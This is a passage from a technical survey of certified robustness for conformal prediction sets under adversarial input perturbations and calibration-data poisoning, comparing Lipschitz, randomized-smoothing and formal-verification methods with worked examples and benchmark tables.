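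Robust coverage also doesn't stop an attacker from changing the set. Suppose the cat image is clean and an attacker then alters it by up to 0.25. Cat and dog must stay in the robust set because both belong to the ordinary set for the clean image. But the attacker might raise fox's logit from −0.688 to as much as −0.438, above the robust set's threshold of −0.474, so the set could grow to {cat, dog, fox}. In general, any label whose clean logit is at least t − 2·L_n·ε might enter the robust set. The attacker can't remove the true label more often than α allows, but may still be able to make the sets too large to be useful.

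### Limits of the method

lip-rcp's guarantee holds for Euclidean distance, and Massena and colleagues leave other norms to future work. A user could convert a limit on the change in each pixel value into a Euclidean radius, but the radius is usually too large to be useful. For a CIFAR-10 image, a limit of 8/255 per value becomes a radius of 1.74, and in the cat example the robust set already contains all four labels at ε = 0.75.

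The experiments also use small radii. A radius of 0.03 is about a fifth of 36/255, the smallest radius in the earlier comparison of certified networks. Massena and colleagues regard larger radii as an open question.

Unlike ordinary conformal prediction, lip-rcp needs a network with a known Lipschitz constant, and in practice that constant must be small relative to the differences between logits. With L_n = 100, even ε = 0.03 would lower the logit threshold by 3. Massena and colleagues therefore tested only networks designed to be 1-Lipschitz, so a user with an ordinary network would probably need to train a new one. For one of their designs on Tiny-ImageNet, the constraint added 9.6% to the running time.

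The constraint can also make a network less accurate, which enlarges the sets before any correction for attacks. The network in the experiment with altered calibration images labelled 72.6% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, and its ordinary prediction sets averaged 2.07 labels. Those of the unconstrained 50-layer network averaged only 1.144 labels with the same kind of score. A fair estimate of how much robustness enlarges the sets should therefore compare the robust sets with the ordinary sets of both the 1-Lipschitz network and the best unconstrained network available.

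## Random noise and formal verification as other ways to bound the score

lip-rcp needs a network with a small known Lipschitz constant. Users of other networks can bound the scores in two other ways. Randomized smoothing averages the score over random noise, and this average changes slowly as the input changes, whatever the network does. Formal verification analyses a network's layers to find out how far its outputs can move around one particular input. Nearly all the resulting methods rely on the same general proof as lip-rcp.

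### RSCP: a score averaged over noise

In randomly smoothed conformal prediction (RSCP), Gendler and colleagues start from any score between 0 and 1, such as one minus the confidence. They add Gaussian noise v with standard deviation σ to every entry of the input, average the score over the noise, and transform the average:

s̃(x, y) = Φ⁻¹(E[s(x + v, y)]).

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most t, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. When the input moves by at most ε, the new score changes by at most ε/σ, so it has Lipschitz constant 1/σ even if the network's Lipschitz constant is very large.

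The worst case that gives the bound is a step function, which equals 1 on one side of a flat boundary and 0 on the other. Among all functions with values between 0 and 1 and a given average under the noise, its average changes fastest as the input moves. If the input lies a distance d inside the region where the function is 1, the noisy input is still in that region with probability Φ(d/σ), so the average is Φ(d/σ). Moving the input by ε straight towards the boundary reduces d by ε, so Φ⁻¹ of the average falls by exactly ε/σ. For any other function, it falls by at most ε/σ.

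The user calibrates with the transformed scores and adds ε/σ to the threshold. Suppose that in the cat example the averages over noise equal the earlier scores and the threshold corresponds to an average of 0.71. With ε = 0.25 and σ = 0.5, the correction ε/σ is 0.5. Since Φ⁻¹(0.71) is 0.55, the robust set contains every label with an average of at most Φ(1.05), or 0.85, which means cat and dog. With σ = 0.2, the limit rises to 0.96 and the set also includes fox.

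A large σ keeps the correction small, but the added noise also obscures the image, which makes the averages less informative. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski found that stronger noise gives larger sets at small radii but makes them grow more slowly as the radius increases. Gendler and colleagues report that a classifier that is not robust to Gaussian noise often produces large, uninformative sets, so in practice users train or fine-tune on noisy images.

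### Sampling error and RSCP+

The average over all possible noise cannot be calculated exactly for a neural network, so RSCP estimates it by running the network on a limited number of noisy copies of the input. On clean data, these estimates are themselves exchangeable scores, so ordinary coverage holds with any number of copies.

But the ε/σ bound applies only to the exact averages. If the estimate is too high for the altered image or too low for the clean one, the two estimated scores can differ by more than ε/σ. The transformation magnifies such errors near 0 and 1. If the exact average is 0.990 and the estimate is 0.995, the score rises from 2.33 to 2.58, an increase equal to half of the correction in the example. Gendler and colleagues left a bound on this error to future work.

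Yan, Romano and Weng (2024), in *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency*, argued that RSCP's robustness guarantee is invalid in practice without such a bound. Their repair, RSCP+, treats the estimate itself as the score and limits how far it can stray from the exact average. By Hoeffding's inequality, an average of N independent numbers between 0 and 1 exceeds its expected value by more than

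√(ln(1/β) / (2N))

with probability at most β. Jeary and colleagues summarise the procedure. RSCP+ raises the calibration threshold by this margin before adding ε/σ, lowers the test scores by a similar margin, and calibrates for coverage of 1 − α + 2β because the margins can fail.

With β = 0.001 and 1,024 noisy copies, the margin is 0.058. If the threshold corresponds to an average of 0.95, adding the margin raises it above 1, so every label enters the prediction set. In tests by Jeary and colleagues with ε of 0.02 or 0.03, RSCP+ returned all the labels on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. Yan and colleagues also proposed shrinking the prediction sets by transforming the scores, with the transformation fitted on a third set of labelled data. This helped, but the results depended heavily on which examples were in the third set, and some random splits still gave all the labels while others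 gave prediction sets of reasonable size.

### CAS: the whole distribution of noisy scores

RSCP's bound must hold for every score function with a given average, including the worst case, which jumps between 0 and 1. Real scores usually vary less, so in CAS (CDF-aware sets), Zargarbashi and colleagues tighten the bound by using the distribution of the noisy copies' scores.

For each of many cut-offs between 0 and 1, CAS estimates the share of noisy copies that score above the cut-off. If the input moves by ε, a share p can fall no lower than Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ). The average score equals the area under the curve of these shares, so the area under the lowered curve is a lower bound on the clean input's average.

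Suppose half of an altered image's noisy copies score 0.6 and half score 0.8, and ε/σ is 0.5. The average is 0.7, and if we know only this average, we can prove that the clean image's average is at least 0.51. With the full distribution, the bound is 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.31, or about 0.66, because the score never falls below 0.6 and the share of copies at 0.8 can't fall below 31%.

CAS can compute these bounds for the calibration examples instead of the test examples. ImageNet has 1,000 labels, so certifying test scores takes 1,000 bounds per image, whereas certifying calibration scores takes one bound per calibration image and none at test time. To allow for sampling error, CAS uses confidence intervals that all hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − η, and calibrates at error level α − η. CAS also works for binary data, such as the features of a graph, where the noise flips random bits.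 The user can then set separate limits on how many bits an attacker adds and deletes.

Requiring so many intervals to hold at once makes the prediction sets larger. With η = 0.1%, 1,000 calibration images and 1,000 labels, each interval may fail with probability at most one in two million. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski found that with 2,000 noisy copies per image and a 90% coverage target, CAS returned all 1,000 labels on ImageNet.

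### BinCP: pass or fail

Zargarbashi and Bojchevski used BinCP (binarized conformal prediction) to reduce the number of noisy copies. Each copy passes if its score is at most a cut-off τ, and a label enters the prediction set if enough copies pass.

The user first fixes the required share, 60% in most of their image experiments. For each calibration image, BinCP finds the smallest cut-off at which 60% of the copies pass with the true label. These cut-offs are valid non-conformity scores, so τ is simply the k-th smallest of them. With ε/σ = 0.5, an attacker can reduce a share of 60% to no less than

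Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.6) − 0.5) = 0.40.

The robust set therefore contains every label for which at least 40% of the copies pass. This one calculation works for all images and labels because the bound depends only on the share of copies that pass. As with a global Lipschitz constant, correcting either the calibration side or the test side gives the same sets.

Pass-or-fail results also have tighter confidence intervals. If none of 150 copies pass, the Clopper–Pearson method, which uses the exact binomial distribution, gives an upper bound of 4.5% on the true passing share at 99.9% confidence, compared with 15.2% from Hoeffding's inequality. On CIFAR-10, BinCP produced small prediction sets with about 150 copies per image. It also works with unbounded scores, such as raw logits, which RSCP and CAS can't use.

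For attacks limited in the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes to all the entries, BinCP can use a type of uniform noise and calculate its effect exactly. This removes the sampling error, so confidence intervals are not needed.

### RCP1: one noisy pass

In *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2025) removed the repeated passes. Their method, RCP1, adds one random draw of noise to each calibration image and one to the test image, then runs split conformal prediction on the noisy images. Because all the noise comes from the same distribution, the noisy examples are still exchangeable.

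The score of a single noisy copy can change abruptly, so no bound on individual scores is possible here. RCP1 instead certifies the probability that the prediction set contains the true label. For a fixed threshold and clean test example, let b be this probability over the noise on the test image. The set either contains the label or doesn't, so the formula for passing shares applies. After an alteration of size ε, the probability is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(b) − ε/σ).

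The user knows only that b averages at least 1 − α across images, but this is enough to bound coverage under attack because the formula is convex in b. If b is 0.9 for every image and ε/σ is 0.5, coverage under attack is at least 78.3%. If b is 1 for half of the images and 0.8 for the other half, the average is still 0.9, but the bound rises to 81.7%. Differences between images can only raise the bound, so the bound for equal b holds for every distribution of b with the same average.

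To keep coverage of 1 − α under attack, the user calibrates for the higher coverage

1 − α′ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) + ε/σ).

For a 90% target, this level is 96.3% with ε/σ = 0.5 and 98.9% with ε/σ = 1. A higher level requires more calibration data. With the 19 images of the earlier example, the threshold at the 96.3% level is infinite, and at least 26 images are needed to make it finite.

RCP1's guarantee is weaker than that of the other methods in one respect, because it holds only on average over fresh noise. With an exact bound on the scores, whenever the ordinary set for the clean image contains the true label, so does the robust set for every altered version. RCP1 does not guarantee this for a particular draw of noise. An attacker who knew the draw in advance could break the coverage, so the user should draw the noise after the image arrives. The sets are also less stable, since running RCP1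 twice on the same image can give different sets.

Certifying coverage instead of scores has the advantage of working for any task. The same argument applies to prediction intervals in regression, and with small changes it limits other kinds of error. In a test on street scenes, Zargarbashi and colleagues marked the region where cars might be and allowed it to miss 15% of the car pixels on average. Protecting against changes of up to 0.06 enlarged the marked region from 8.3% of the image to 11.0%.

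### VRCP: bounds from formal verification

Verifiably robust conformal prediction (VRCP), developed by Jeary and colleagues, uses formal verification instead of random noise. A verification program computes proven upper and lower limits on each output of the network over all inputs within ε of a given input, and VRCP converts these into limits on the score.

The simplest verifiers pass ranges from layer to layer. This is fast, but the resulting bounds can be very loose. Suppose an input lies between −1 and 1, two hidden units each copy it, and the output subtracts one unit from the other. The output is always 0, but a program that stores only ranges would compute a range of −2 to 2. CROWN, one of the verifiers in these experiments, keeps track of linear formulas in the input, so the two terms cancel. It still replaces each ReLU with straight lines above and below it, and the resulting looseness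 builds up over many layers. Complete verifiers find the exact range but are far too slow for large networks.

Of VRCP's two versions, VRCP-I corrects the test scores and VRCP-C corrects the calibration scores, so VRCP-C handles test images at normal speed. VRCP-I gave slightly smaller prediction sets and lets the user choose a new ε for each input, while VRCP-C needs recalibration whenever ε changes. On CIFAR-100, verification took about 7.2 seconds per image. At that speed, verifying the 4,500 calibration images for VRCP-C would take about nine hours, once for each ε.

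The table gives average set sizes with a coverage target of 90%. The networks within each column are the same.

| Method | CIFAR-10, ε = 0.03 | CIFAR-100, ε = 0.02 | Tiny-ImageNet, ε = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sets | 1.7 | 6.7 | 38.2 |
| RSCP+ | 10 (all) | 100 (all) | 200 (all) |
| RSCP+ with transformed scores | 8.4 | 26.4 | 90.6 |
| VRCP-I | 4.5 | 22.5 | 72.5 |
| VRCP-C | 5.0 | 23.7 | 77.8 |

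Under a standard attack at these radii, the ordinary sets still covered 87.8%, 89.0% and 88.6% of the true labels. The attack reduced coverage only slightly, but certified protection more than doubled the set size on CIFAR-10. A stronger attack might reduce coverage further, though probably not enough to explain all the extra labels. The bounds must also be loose, since VRCP-I covered the true labels of 98.6% of the attacked CIFAR-10 images.

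Unlike the noise methods that came before it, VRCP works with any norm that the verifier supports. For CIFAR-10 attacks that change each pixel value by up to 0.001, about a quarter of the smallest step in an 8-bit image, VRCP-I returned 2.26 labels on average, compared with 1.74 for ordinary conformal sets.

VRCP also works for regression. With conformalized quantile regression, VRCP-I replaces the predicted lower quantile with its proven minimum and the upper quantile with its proven maximum, then widens the interval by q at each end as usual. If the model predicts an interval from 10 to 20, and the verifier proves that changes within ε can't push the lower end below 9 or the upper end above 21.5, the robust interval runs from 9 − q to 21.5 + q. Jeary and colleagues tested this on simulated games where several agents move around a plane and the model predicts their total reward. In one game,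 altering every input by up to 0.04 reduced the coverage of ordinary intervals to 74.5%. VRCP-C covered 96.6% with intervals 64% longer.

### Random alterations instead of the worst one

All the guarantees so far hold even for the most harmful alteration within the radius. In 2023, Subhankar Ghosh and colleagues proposed a weaker guarantee, called probabilistically robust conformal prediction. According to Jeary and colleagues, it draws alterations from a chosen probability distribution and requires the prediction sets to handle only a certain proportion of them.

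The two kinds of guarantee can differ greatly. Suppose that for every image, 2% of the alterations within ε push the true label out of the set. Random alterations then leave coverage at 98%, but an attacker who can find the harmful ones reduces it to zero. The guarantee against random alterations is weaker, but it allows smaller sets and is suitable for sensor noise or similar accidents if the chosen distribution is realistic.

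Ghosh and colleagues' calculation looks much like BinCP's. For each example, they take a high quantile of the scores over random alterations, then a conformal quantile of the results. BinCP also takes a quantile over noise, but the user adds that noise as part of the procedure. BinCP then lowers the required share to allow for the worst alteration an attacker could make before the noise is added. RCP1 likewise averages only over the user's noise, not over the attacker's choices.

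### Requirements and cost

The next table compares what the methods need. "Outputs only" means that the user can treat the network as a black box.

| Method | Access to the network | Limits on the attack | Work per test image |
|---|---|---|---|
| lip-rcp | known, small Lipschitz constant | Euclidean | one pass |
| RSCP+ | outputs only, bounded score | Euclidean | about 1,000 passes in tests |
| CAS | outputs only, bounded score | Euclidean, bit flips | 1,000 to 2,000 passes in tests |
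| BinCP | outputs only, any score | Euclidean, ℓ1, bit flips | about 150 passes on CIFAR-10 |
| RCP1 | outputs only, any score | any with a suitable noise certificate | one pass |
| VRCP-I | all weights, small or medium network | any norm the verifier supports | verification of the image |
| VRCP-C | all weights, small or medium network | any norm the verifier supports | one pass |

The number of passes matters most for large models. In the RCP1 experiments, Zargarbashi and colleagues removed the noise with a 552-million-parameter diffusion model and then classified the images with a vision transformer. One pass over 1,000 ImageNet images took 33 seconds on one H100 processor. BinCP needed about 128 passes per image to produce sets of similar size, which took 1 hour and 11 minutes.

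### Set sizes at very small radii

Massena and colleagues compared lip-rcp with CAS on ImageNet at ε = 0.02, with a 90% target and 1,024 noisy copies for CAS.

| | lip-rcp | CAS |
|---|---|---|
| Average set size | 111 | 1,000 (all) |
| Coverage on test images | 97.4% | 100% |
| Time per image | 0.012 s | 7.9 s |
| Images for calibration and testing | 50,000 | 500 |

The small sample for CAS doesn't explain the gap, since Massena and colleagues also ran lip-rcp on 500 images, where it averaged 118.5 labels. However, lip-rcp used a 1-Lipschitz network trained for robustness, while CAS used a 50-layer network with standard training, which doesn't prepare a network for noise.

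The CIFAR-10 comparison from the previous section is fairer because lip-rcp (1.89 labels) and CAS (2.30 labels) used the same 1-Lipschitz network at ε = 0.03. A run took 10 seconds with lip-rcp and 2,615 seconds with CAS. CROWN ran out of memory on this network, so VRCP has no result.

Even this comparison favours lip-rcp somewhat, because the network was designed for it. Massena and colleagues also set σ to 2ε without tuning and acknowledge that a better choice might improve CAS's results. At ε = 0.03, σ is only 0.06 and the correction ε/σ is 0.5. With σ = 0.25, a common choice for networks trained on noise, the correction would be 0.12. The difference in speed is more reliable, because it comes mainly from the 1,024 passes.

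Results at such tiny radii show which bounds are tight, but they describe little protection against a real attacker.

### Set sizes at larger radii

BinCP and RCP1 give useful sets at radii more than ten times as large. The table shows average set sizes on CIFAR-10 with a 90% coverage target, σ = 0.5 and a network trained on noisy images. The BinCP sizes are calculated from the RCP1 sizes and the published differences between the two methods.

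| Radius | RCP1, 1 pass | BinCP, 100 passes | BinCP, 150 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 2.7 | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| 0.12 | 2.9 | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| 0.25 | 3.7 | 4.2 | 3.8 |
| 0.37 | 4.5 | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| 0.50 | 5.3 | 5.1 | 4.6 |
| 0.75 | 10 (all) | 10 (all) | 5.9 |

RCP1 does better at small radii, and BinCP does better at large ones if the user can run 150 passes. RCP1 probably jumps to all ten labels at radius 0.75 because the calibration set was too small. At that radius it has to calibrate for 99.7% coverage, which requires about 370 images, and the experiment used roughly 205. With more calibration data the threshold would be finite, although the sets could still be large.

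On ImageNet, with a 50-layer network trained on noise, RCP1's sets averaged 14 labels at radius 0.06, 34 at 0.25 and 98 at 0.50. At 1.00 they contained all 1,000 labels. At radius 0.25, 43% of the sets had at most ten labels, so some of the others must have been very large to bring the average to 34.

Noise compares better with lip-rcp here than it did in the comparison with CAS. RCP1 returned 14 labels at three times the radius at which lip-rcp returned 111, and both need only one pass. The networks again differ, so the gap doesn't show that noise gives tighter bounds than a Lipschitz constant. It may exist mainly because ordinary networks trained on noise are more accurate on ImageNet than 1-Lipschitz ones. On CIFAR-10 at very small radii, Zargarbashi and colleagues also report smaller sets than the published results for lip-rcp and VRCP, but with a vision transformer that is 97.9% accurate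 on clean images.

RCP1 or BinCP is therefore the better starting point for a user who wants small prediction sets from a large existing model. But lip-rcp always returns the same set for the same image, and its guarantee doesn't depend on hiding any random numbers from the attacker.

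## Guaranteed coverage of ordinary prediction sets under attack

A user who finds robust prediction sets too large can keep the ordinary sets and prove how far an attack can lower their coverage. This option is most attractive when the loss of coverage is small. Gendler and colleagues attacked ordinary sets on three image benchmarks with a coverage target of 90%, at a radius of 0.125 for the CIFAR images and 0.25 for ImageNet. The sets in both rows of the table are not corrected for attacks.

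| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network and score | 27.3% | 29.2% | 38.0% |
| Network trained on noise, score averaged over noise | 86.8% | 87.1% | 88.1% |

Some users could accept 87% coverage in return for smaller sets. But coverage was measured under particular attacks, and a better attack might lower it further.

### The restrictive set

Let s⁺(x, y) be a proven upper bound on the score of label y over all inputs within ε of the clean input x. Massena and colleagues define the restrictive prediction set as

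R_ε(x) = {y : s⁺(x, y) ≤ q}.

It contains the labels that no attack within ε can push above the threshold. If the true label is in R_ε(X), it is therefore also in the ordinary set for every altered version X̃, and

P(Y ∈ C(X̃)) ≥ P(Y ∈ R_ε(X)).

The right-hand side involves only clean examples, so a user can estimate it from labelled data without running any attack. The restrictive set serves only to calculate the bound, and users still receive the ordinary set.

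In the cat example, an attack with ε = 0.25 can raise a score by at most 0.25. The score for cat can rise from 0.38 to 0.63, which is still below the threshold of 0.71, but the score for dog can rise from 0.70 to 0.95, so the restrictive set is {cat}. No attack within the radius can remove the correct label from the prediction set if the picture shows a cat, but an attack might if it shows a dog.

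A true label is guaranteed to stay in the set if its clean score is at most 0.71 − 0.25 = 0.46. Of the 19 calibration scores, 14 meet this condition. (The tighter bound, which shifts the logit, raises the limit to 0.474 and admits a fifteenth.) This fraction, 14/19 or 74%, does not by itself establish a lower bound on coverage under attack.

### The error in the first bounds

The fraction 14/19 is not a valid bound. It comes from a small sample, and the same 19 scores also determined the threshold.

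Gendler and colleagues published a bound of this kind as their Theorem 2. The bound is the largest level τ for which the calibration score of rank ⌈(n+1)τ⌉ is at most q minus the largest possible score change. Here that rank is 14, so τ = 14/20 = 70%. Massena and colleagues found a mistake in the theorem. It bounds coverage averaged over all calibration sets, which is a fixed number, by τ, which varies with the calibration set. The proof relies on a lemma that holds only for a level fixed in advance.

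The bound can fail even in a simple case. Suppose true-label scores are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the attack always adds the full 0.25. With 19 calibration images, average coverage is 90% on clean inputs and 65% under attack. But τ is at least 70% for about 26% of calibration sets, and the theorem's guarantee is too high for all of them.

Massena and colleagues found the same mistake in the second part of a proposition that Zargarbashi and colleagues published with CAS. The error affects only the bounds for ordinary sets, so the guarantees for enlarged sets in both papers still hold. The error also matters less with more calibration data. In the example, 5,000 calibration images would reduce the standard deviation of τ to about 0.6 percentage points.

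### An audit with fresh data

The repair is to evaluate the restrictive sets on m new labelled examples that played no part in choosing q. Given the calibration set, q is then a constant. If the data are i.i.d., the number of new examples whose true label falls outside the restrictive set has a binomial distribution. For a miss rate p, the probability of at most k misses is

F(k; p) = Σⱼ₌₀ᵏ (m choose j) pʲ (1−p)ᵐ⁻ʲ.

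The paper's main text misprints the last exponent as j. The lower bound on coverage is 1 minus the largest p for which F(k; p) is at least δ, where k is the observed number of misses and δ is the acceptable chance that the bound is wrong.

Suppose 740 of 1,000 new examples qualify at ε = 0.25, leaving 260 misses. With δ = 5%, the largest miss rate compatible with this result is about 28.4%, so the user can state with 95% confidence that coverage under attack is at least about 0.72. Hoeffding's inequality would give a weaker bound of 0.70.

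This bound applies to the specific threshold in use, whereas the usual conformal guarantee holds on average over calibration sets. If the user finds the bound too low and raises q, the new threshold needs a fresh evaluation set, unless the user allowed for several thresholds from the start.

### One bound for every radius

The 95% confidence applies to a single radius chosen in advance. Because the strength of an attack is usually unknown, a user may want bounds for many radii, but computing more bounds raises the chance that at least one is wrong. Massena and colleagues therefore proved a bound that holds for all radii at once.

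Let γ(ε) be the coverage of the ordinary sets under any given attack of size at most ε. Let γ⁻(ε) be the binomial lower bound from the restrictive sets, and γ⁺(ε) the corresponding upper bound from the enlarged robust sets, which contain every label that an attack could bring into the ordinary set. Compute both with error probability δ/(2m−2) instead of δ. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the evaluation data,

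γ⁻(ε) − 1/m ≤ γ(ε) ≤ γ⁺(ε) + 1/m for every ε > 0.

The main statement of the theorem omits the two 1/m terms, but the appendix proves only the version that includes them. The difference is 0.1 percentage points for 1,000 examples. The theorem assumes i.i.d. data, a score that varies continuously with the input, and an input space that is closed and convex, such as the space of all possible lists of pixel values.

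The proof uses the fact that the coverage of the restrictive sets can only fall as ε grows. We can therefore choose at most m − 1 radii such that coverage changes by at most 1/m between neighbouring ones. The binomial bound fails at each of these radii with probability at most δ/(2m−2), so the total error probability for the lower bounds is at most δ/2. The remaining δ/2 is for the upper bounds. Between the chosen radii, the bound can be off by at most 1/m.

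With the 740 qualifying examples and δ = 5%, the lower bound at ε = 0.25 drops from 0.72 to about 0.68. In return, the user may also read off the bound at any other radius.

An older result, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality, does slightly better in this example. For each evaluation example, there is a largest radius at which its true label is still in the restrictive set. The share of examples that survive a given radius is then an ordinary cumulative distribution read from the top down. The DKW inequality limits the sampling error of such a curve everywhere at once, to

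√(ln(1/δ) / (2m)),

or 3.9 points here, so the lower bound is 0.70. The binomial version is tighter when coverage is close to 100%.

With a global Lipschitz constant, the user can reuse the calibration data, because the DKW inequality holds for all cut-offs simultaneously, including those chosen after looking at the scores. For the 19 calibration images, subtracting the allowance of 28 points from 14/19 gives a valid but weak lower bound of 46%. With 1,000 calibration images, the allowance would again be 3.9 points. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) uses a related correction for enlarged thresholds. It allows the assumed limit on how much the scores can change to depend on the calibration data, but calibrates at the stricter level α − √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

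### Audits on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Massena and colleagues audited ordinary prediction sets with δ = 0.0001. On CIFAR-10 they used 3,000 images for calibration and 5,000 for evaluation, and repeated the audit on 20 random splits. The Lipschitz bound gave higher guaranteed coverage than the formal verifier CROWN, but CROWN had to be run on a smaller network, so the comparison doesn't isolate the quality of the bounds.

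For CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet and ImageNet, they could audit only the 1-Lipschitz networks, because verification was too slow for the others. The ImageNet audit used 15,000 calibration images and 35,000 evaluation images. They conclude that auditing robust networks preserves the small, informative sets of ordinary conformal prediction while guaranteeing an error rate under attack. The sets stay small because an audit doesn't change them, so its practical value depends on whether the guaranteed coverage is high enough.

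Sampling error reduces that coverage only slightly. If 90% of the true labels are in the restrictive sets, the theorem's lower bound is about 87.4% with 5,000 evaluation images and 89.0% with 35,000. If an audit gives a much lower figure, the cause must therefore be the network, the threshold or a loose bound on the scores. A strong attack helps distinguish these causes, because the worst possible coverage lies between the audited bound and the coverage under the best known attack. If the audit guarantees 70% and no known attack lowers coverage below 85%, a tighter bound might recover much of the difference.

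The amount of computation an audit needs depends on how the user bounds the scores. With a global Lipschitz constant L, the critical radius of each evaluation example is (q − s)/L, where s is the clean score of its true label, so one pass per image yields the whole curve of coverage against radius. A verifier has to analyse every image again for each radius.

### Altered calibration data

An attacker can poison the calibration data by altering examples to lower the threshold, and the coverage guarantee of 1 − α can then fail. An audit on clean data is still valid for any threshold set before the audit.

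If an attacker changes j scores, the threshold moves by at most j places in the sorted list. The clean threshold therefore can't exceed the observed score of rank k + j, so using that score as the threshold keeps the coverage guarantee. This holds however large the changes are, and even if the attacker changes labels instead of images. In the example with 19 images, this rule gives no finite threshold if the attacker alters two images, whereas the Lipschitz bound is 0.71 + 0.25 = 0.96 however many images the attacker alters.

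The next table adds ranks and coverage to the CIFAR-10 result of Massena and colleagues mentioned earlier. That result is for 4,750 calibration images, a 90% coverage target and alterations of up to ε = 0.25.

| Altered images allowed for | Highest rank of the clean threshold | Average set size | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,276 | 2.07 | – |
| 6 | 4,282 | 2.07 | 89.8% |
| 50 | 4,326 | 2.19 | 90.9% |

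The ranks follow from the counting rule. Between the last two rows, the rank rises by 44 places, or 0.9% of the list, which is close to the measured 1.1-point rise in coverage. For 6 altered images, the set size increases from 2.069 to 2.070, far less than it varies between calibration sets.

Changed labels do more damage when labelled data are scarce. Zargarbashi and colleagues found that, with an unprotected threshold on CIFAR-10, the worst single label change lowered coverage from 89.7% to 87.2%, and two changes lowered it to 85.9%. Their protected thresholds restored coverage to about 90%, but raised the average set size from 1.41 labels to 1.58 for one change and 1.62 for two. They describe their calibration sets as having 100 to 150 examples, but moving the threshold by one place in a ranking of 100 scores changes coverage by only about 1 point, so the set in this test may have been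 smaller.

Protection requires much larger prediction sets if an attacker could have altered every calibration image rather than just a few. At a radius of 0.25, sets from CAS averaged 1.76 labels when Zargarbashi and colleagues allowed for three altered images and 7.32 when they allowed for every image to be altered. In the second case, the user has to assume the worst possible change to every score, just as for attacks on the test images.

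### Accidental errors in the calibration data

Accidental errors are usually less harmful than deliberate ones. *Split Conformal Prediction under Data Contamination* (Clarkson, Xu and colleagues, 2024) studies the case where a small fraction of the calibration scores comes from a different distribution. Suppose this fraction is 5%, the target coverage is 90% and the calibration set is large. If all the contaminating scores lie above the threshold, coverage on clean test examples rises to 0.90/0.95, or 94.7%. If they all lie below it, coverage falls only to 0.85/0.95, or 89.5%.

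An attacker who can choose which 5% of the examples to alter can lower coverage to 85% by picking those with the highest scores and moving their scores below the threshold. Random replacement does less damage because most of the scores it replaces were already below the threshold.

Real contamination often produces high scores. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) reports that outliers in the calibration data tend to make conformal p-values too large. The resulting tests raise fewer false alarms than the chosen error level allows, but they miss more genuine outliers. For prediction sets, larger p-values mean more labels in each set.

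### Voting among separately calibrated sets

The counting rule deals with altered examples, but an attacker might also insert or delete examples. *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning* (Scholten and Günnemann, 2024) limits the influence of any one example by dividing the calibration data into separate parts. A fixed function of the input, such as the sum of its pixel values, determines which part an example belongs to. Each part gives its own threshold and prediction set, and the final set contains the labels that appear in enough of these sets.

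With ten parts and a 90% target, a label needs at least eight votes. An inserted or deleted example affects only one part, so a label with all ten votes stays in the set after any two insertions or deletions. This guarantee applies to one particular input, like a pointwise certificate, and the same method can also guarantee that an attacker can't add labels. Scholten and Günnemann protect the training data similarly, by training a separate classifier on each part of it and basing the score on how many classifiers vote for a label.

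The method's guarantee for clean data has a weakness because the required number of votes comes from a binomial distribution, which treats the ten votes on a label as independent, but they all depend on the same test image. The true label gets eight votes only if its score is no higher than the third-lowest of the ten thresholds, and that threshold tends to be lower than a typical one. With 19 images in each part, every separate set has 90% coverage, but the final set has only about 87%. With 475 images per part, the shortfall is about 1 percentage point. A user can compensate by calibrating the parts at a slightly stricter level.

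### Calibrating on attacked images

Another response to attacks is to alter the calibration data. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (Qian and Xing, 2025) attacks every calibration image and sets the threshold from the resulting scores. If an attacker applies exactly the same procedure to every test image, the altered calibration and test examples are exchangeable, and the ordinary coverage guarantee holds.

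The attacker's strength is usually unknown, so Qian and Xing ask how far it can differ from the strength used in calibration before coverage leaves a tolerance band of 88% to 92%. They derive an approximate answer for small attacks. In their analysis, a stronger calibration attack raises the threshold and shifts the range of tolerable test attacks upwards.

They tested this with a vision transformer and a one-step attack that changes each pixel value by up to a fixed amount. The table gives coverage on CIFAR-10 for two versions of the network, each trained on attacked images and calibrated with an attack of 8/255.

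| Strength of the test attack | Trained on attacks of 4/255 | Trained on attacks of 12/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 93.6% | 70.7% |
| 5/255 | 92.3% | 85.7% |
| 8/255 | 90.7% | 90.0% |
| 11/255 | 88.6% | 91.6% |
| 14/255 | 86.1% | 92.0% |

The first network's results match the analysis, and its coverage stays within the band for test attacks from 6/255 to 11/255. The second network's coverage is lowest under the weakest attack, the opposite of what the analysis predicts. Its results also contradict the claim about calibration strength, since doubling the calibration attack from 8/255 to 16/255 lowered coverage from 91.2% to 88.8% under a test attack of 10/255. This is probably because the network learned to recognise the pattern that the one-step attack leaves in an image, which is fainter when the attack is weak.

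The second network's prediction sets averaged about 1.1 labels, compared with 4.4 for the first, so a user who looked only at set size and at coverage under the calibration attack would have preferred the second network. A threshold based on proven worst-case scores guarantees coverage under every attack up to the chosen radius, including weaker ones. An attack run during calibration finds only one harmful change per image, and the true worst-case score may be higher.

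Attacked calibration images can still be useful when the user knows how inputs will change. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) treats lost coverage in network intrusion detection as a mismatch between calibration and test data. It proposes avoiding the mismatch by computing the score from a description of the traffic that the attacker's permitted changes do not affect. The altered and clean examples then have the same score, so the restrictive set equals the ordinary set and no coverage is lost. The guarantee covers only the changes that the description was designed to ignore.

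## Conformal calibration of certificates, planners and controllers

In the methods so far, a certificate helps prediction sets keep their coverage. Conversely, a user can replace a slow certificate with a fast test that is sometimes wrong, and use conformal calibration to limit how often it errs. The error is then a wrong approval, so the user needs a version of conformal prediction that handles errors other than leaving the true label out of the prediction set.

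### Conformal risk control

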